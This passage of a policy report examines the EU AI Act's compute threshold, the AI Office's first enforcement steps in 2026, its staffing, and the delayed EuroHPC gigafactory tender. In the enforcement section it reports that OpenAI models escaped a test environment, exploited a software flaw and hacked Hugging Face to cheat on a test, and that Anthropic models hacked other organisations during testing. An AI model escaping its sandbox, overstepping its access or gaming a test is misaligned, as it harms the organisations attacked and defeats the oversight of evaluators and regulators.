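The operator could also easily notice when a customer is approaching the threshold, because 5.6 million chip-hours would appear on the bill. It wouldn't know the exact training compute, since some of those hours might go to failed experiments or to running finished models. The tender's screening covers who the customers are and whether they threaten the EU's interests or security. None of the award criteria gives points for tracking how much compute goes into a single model. This seems a missed opportunity, because such tracking could remind developers of their duty to notify with little effort from the operator.

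### Whether 10^25 is still the right threshold

European developers have already crossed the threshold without gigafactories. Epoch AI's list includes two Mistral models, one of which, Mistral Large 2, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the figure for Grok-3. Because Mistral released both models before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act.

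One objection is that the presumption now applies to models far behind the most advanced ones, although the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models. A European company that spends €14 million on computing to catch up must notify the Commission and, unless it wins an exemption, evaluate systemic risks much as the leading laboratories do, but with far less revenue to cover the cost. If the gigafactories give more companies access to large-scale computing, more companies that are still catching up will fall into the stricter class.

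Defenders of the threshold can reply that if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it is just as dangerous after a competitor has built a better one. Training methods have also improved, so training with 10^25 FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Providers can rebut the presumption, and the Code of Practice already reduces some of the work for models that are similar to, or safer than, ones that have been assessed.

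The reply is a good argument for regulating dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't fit the Act's wording very well. If a model must match the frontier to have high-impact capabilities, then one trained with a fortieth of the leading models' compute will often not qualify, however worrying it is. The Commission could still designate the model, but only if it found equivalent capabilities or impact. An absolute standard for dangerous capabilities would address this more directly, but legislators would have to agree on how to measure them.

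Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would be simpler. Both Mistral models and most gigafactory customers would fall below it, since 1,000 chips would take more than six years to reach it. A developer using a full large site would still cross it in 23 days. But the change would weaken oversight of publicly supported models. In the example above, the EU's first-phase training time at one large site comes to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP over five years, so no open model trained only on that time would be presumed to have systemic risk. The AI Office would have to find the dangerous ones through the scientific panel's alerts and its own monitoring.

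The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. It has not adopted one, and in December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25.

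## Enforcement, delay and the argument over investment and safety, August to December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three days after EuroHPC opened the gigafactory tender. The AI Office used that power within a month. The tender has gone more slowly, and EuroHPC has twice given bidders for the medium-scale sites more time.

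The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 EU law amending the AI Act, left the duties for models with systemic risk in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sifts job applications, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists new bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, and ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* mentions simpler obligations for smaller organisations. Neither describes any relief for models above 10^25 FLOP. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised providers of such models to review their compliance with all four extra duties.

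### The first formal requests

The AI Office had already spent a year in technical talks with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

Such cases emerged just before the enforcement powers took effect. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on the test they were taking. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil,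 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. In its questions, the Office now assumed that companies had used the previous year to prepare.

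The safety questions covered much of what the Code of Practice asks for. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by Euractiv, describes questions to selected developers on four matters:

- how they stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model;
- what access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
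- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission did not name these developers. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Office had left some companies out because it was already in close dialogue with them.

The AI Office also asked about the physical protection of the infrastructure. A developer that trains its model in a gigafactory doesn't run the building, so it would depend on the operator for physical security and would need the operator's records to answer the question.

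The Commission sharpened its tone in September. Asked about OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help), its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also raised the possibility of recalling a model, the strongest measure in the Act, which the Commission had not previously done publicly over specific incidents.

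In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies had volunteered documents about the two summer incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still gathering information in late November, nearly four months after gaining its enforcement powers.

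### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the summer's incidents. The New York Times called the Hugging Face case a murky area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model clearly supports this exemption, since it leaves out models still in development.

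A good argument on the other side is that a provider's duties to notify the Commission and to mitigate systemic risks both normally start before it releases the model. It would be strange if the law required a company to plan for loss of control during development but imposed no duties when that happened.

The AI Office can make some progress without settling the question. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market and both signed the Code, so the Office can ask what an incident in testing implies for the risk assessment of those models. The November questions seem to take this approach. A fine for the hack itself would be harder to defend in court. The same uncertainty would apply to a developer in a gigafactory whose unreleased model attacked someone else's systems. If that developer were a start-up with nothing on the market, the Office would also have no marketed model whose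 risk assessment it could ask about, as it does with OpenAI.

### Seventy-one people

Counts of the AI Office's staff vary with which units they include. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that before August the Office as a whole had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a total of 71 when the unit for regulation and compliance is added.

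The Commission is hiring. McNeil reported an expansion of 38 people at the end of July, while Politis expected about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. These may well be the same jobs, in which case many of the new staff will not arrive until 2027. Senior posts have taken a long time to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, apparently from 2025, reported that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed the previous December. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

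Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. As a rough estimate, if four officials spent 20 days on each of the Code's four compulsory risks, one model would take 320 working days, or about a year and a half of one person's time. Evaluating the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted above the threshold by mid-2025 would occupy the entire unit of 36 people for about 16 months, and developers have released many more since.

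Companies do most of the testing themselves and must normally bring in outside evaluators, so the Office doesn't need to test every model. It can appoint experts from its 60-member scientific panel to evaluate a model when a provider's information is insufficient or the panel raises an alert, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. New tools let whistleblowers at AI companies, and businesses that build on their models, report suspected violations. Still, the Office can check only a few models closely, and for the rest it depends on what the companies report.

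Since August the AI Office has also had to enforce transparency rules and prohibitions for AI systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

### The tender slips

EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for all bids. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December, and on 5 November it gave the medium-scale sites another nine weeks.

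| | Large-scale sites | Medium-scale sites |
|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Current deadline | 3 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Likely start, if operators need the full 18 months | second half of 2028 | late 2028 or early 2029 |

The starting dates are estimates that assume EuroHPC takes about as long to choose the winners as it first planned. Agence Europe gives a maximum of 18 months from signing the contract, so a consortium that expands an existing site could open sooner. A dispute over the award or a slow negotiation with investors would push the dates back.

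EuroHPC JU said the November extension would give all member states time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. Participating states must at least match the EU's contribution, so a consortium can't rely on the EU money until its government has found the national share. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, which means national budgets must provide at least another €1 billion.

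*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion effort, with about €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. *Sliby vs. realita* (Sedlák) presents the €10 billion as a cut from the €20 billion that the Commission first promised. The two sums are hard to compare because the earlier fund was meant to include private as well as public money.

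Little has been reported about bids. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended the deadline after receiving none. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because consortia preparing a multibillion-euro tender have little reason to submit three weeks early, particularly while governments are still deciding what they will pay, but it does show that no consortium was ready well before the deadline.

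České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecommunications company, is building a data centre near Prague that it could expand into a gigafactory, and it still intends to bid, according to Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026). Sedlák reports that two partners, Spain's Multiverse Computing and Germany's Polarise, want to take tens of megawatts of capacity between them. Portugal has planned a bid for Sines, a port with undersea cables and ample power, and would spend up to €200 million of national money on computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). None of these reports shows that a bid had reached EuroHPC by the December deadline.

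The delay has annoyed at least one bidder. Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the Czech project, told Sedlák that another unexpected postponement looked unprofessional and that Europe needed to invest rather than wait for more paperwork. Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce also said that German investors worry about bureaucracy in Portugal. Both complaints are about getting data centres built, and neither man is reported as blaming the AI Act, so their complaints are not evidence that they oppose its safety rules.

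### Whether the duties hold European developers back

Germany and France argued against the duties on competitiveness grounds in November 2023, and that argument continues. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, and the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to regulate more. They were weighing the economic and geopolitical harm that could result if other countries didn't follow.

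The strongest part of this case is that some compliance costs are fixed. Suppose that assessing a model's risks takes ten people who cost €150,000 each a year. That is about 11% of the €14 million in computing needed to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only 0.3% of the roughly €540 million that a 90-day run on 100,000 chips would cost at the same price. Both shares are too high because developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, but a small company would still spend a larger share of its budget on compliance. The figure of about 1% that Hacker cited in 2023 may be too low for a first model from a company with no safety team.

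But the duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. A European developer can't avoid them as easily, since the EU is its home market, but it faces no stricter rules there than its rivals. Most customers of a gigafactory would never reach the threshold. The fixed costs are a good reason to make compliance cheaper for models well behind the frontier, as the Code already does in places, but a weaker reason to drop the assessment, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's with the same abilities.

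The disadvantage would also shrink if other countries adopted similar rules. The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American midterm elections in November, although von der Leyen expected talks to take time.

Virkkunen rejects the idea that safety and innovation are opposed. Uuk reports that at a conference in the autumn she argued that "pro-innovation regulation" builds the trust that innovation depends on. When enforcement began, she had spoken of AI that "people and businesses can understand and trust". Her argument is plausible, because a hospital or a bank can't inspect the inside of a model and may be more willing to buy one if a regulator has looked at the developer's tests.

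But this is a prediction about customers, and Virkkunen's reported remarks included no evidence that the Act has made any of them more willing to use AI. Buyers may care more about price and quality. Trust would also depend on the AI Office catching serious problems, so the staffing figures weaken the Commission's argument. Virkkunen was defending the Act in these remarks, not the gigafactories. McNeil connects the two, describing an EU strategy that combines digital regulation with investment in infrastructure.

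### Supervision and the terms of public money

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want the Act to work. Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's party, said after the summer's incidents that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also complained that the Commission had neglected the question of who pays when AI causes harm. In an opinion article apparently from early 2025, well before the enforcement powers began, he counted about 85 people at the AI Office, with only around 30 implementing the Act, and called for more than 200 to do that work.

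The Office has grown since then, and it opened its first inquiries within weeks of getting its powers, which is not especially slow for a new regulator. But Voss is still right about the scale of the problem, since 71 people in two units is far fewer than 200.

In November three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders with two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and that AI systems had already attacked European IT systems. They asked the Commission to follow its information requests with model evaluations and, where needed, fines and the removal of models from the market. Their most useful point is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify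 those declarations, including how much compute was used.

The signatories also argue that stronger enforcement would benefit European companies. That could be true if enforcement mainly exposed failures at the American laboratories, but a European company above the threshold would face the same evaluations. The case for verification doesn't depend on this argument, because a regulator has to be able to check training compute estimates to be sure which models belong in the stricter class.

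Neither Voss's interview nor the letter, as Uuk summarises them, compares the cost of supervision with the money for gigafactories or calls for the EU to attach safety conditions to that money. The case for such conditions is still easy to make, because EuroHPC will be a customer with a long contract and can demand information that the AI Office would otherwise have to investigate to get, such as records of how much compute a project used. The objections are that each extra condition adds paperwork to a tender whose bidders already complain about paperwork, and that developers above the threshold must meet the AI Act's duties anyway.

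The objection is stronger against new safety tests than against record-keeping. Passing the operator's billing data to the AI Office, with the developer's knowledge, would cost little and give the Office an independent check on at least the projects that use public computing time.

### Doubts about what the gigafactories are for

*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, points out that gigafactory operators must finance construction upfront and that the EU's purchases guarantee only part of their revenue. Operators therefore need other large customers from the start. Because European demand may not be large enough at first, the tender lets American cloud companies fill that role, even though the gigafactories are supposed to reduce those companies' dominance.

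Open Future also questions whether European companies, researchers and public bodies will need this kind and scale of computing. It argues that by building ahead of demand, the EU is steering European AI towards approaches that need very large data centres. Its criticism is about sovereignty and the use of public money, not the AI Act or model safety.

The Commission can reply that demand may never appear if nobody builds the sites, since a European start-up can't plan a frontier model around chips it can't expect to rent. The tender also requires bidders to show letters of intent or contracts from customers, and to explain how they would become less dependent on a few large customers. These precautions are sensible, but they don't commit anyone to train a frontier model. An operator could run a healthy business by filling a site with companies that use existing models.

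Stan describes the sites as a way to train frontier models without depending on the United States, though their chips will still be American. Timing is a further reason for doubt. If the first site opens in the second half of 2028, a 90-day training run would finish in early autumn at the earliest. Even at full scale, such a run would use less compute than the estimate for Grok-3, a model from early 2025, so European developers would need much better methods, or several sites working together, to catch up with the leading laboratories.

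The AI Act's duties could apply even if the gigafactories never produce a frontier model. If cloud companies took 60% of a large site's first 40,000 chips, a developer using the other 16,000 could still pass 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days.
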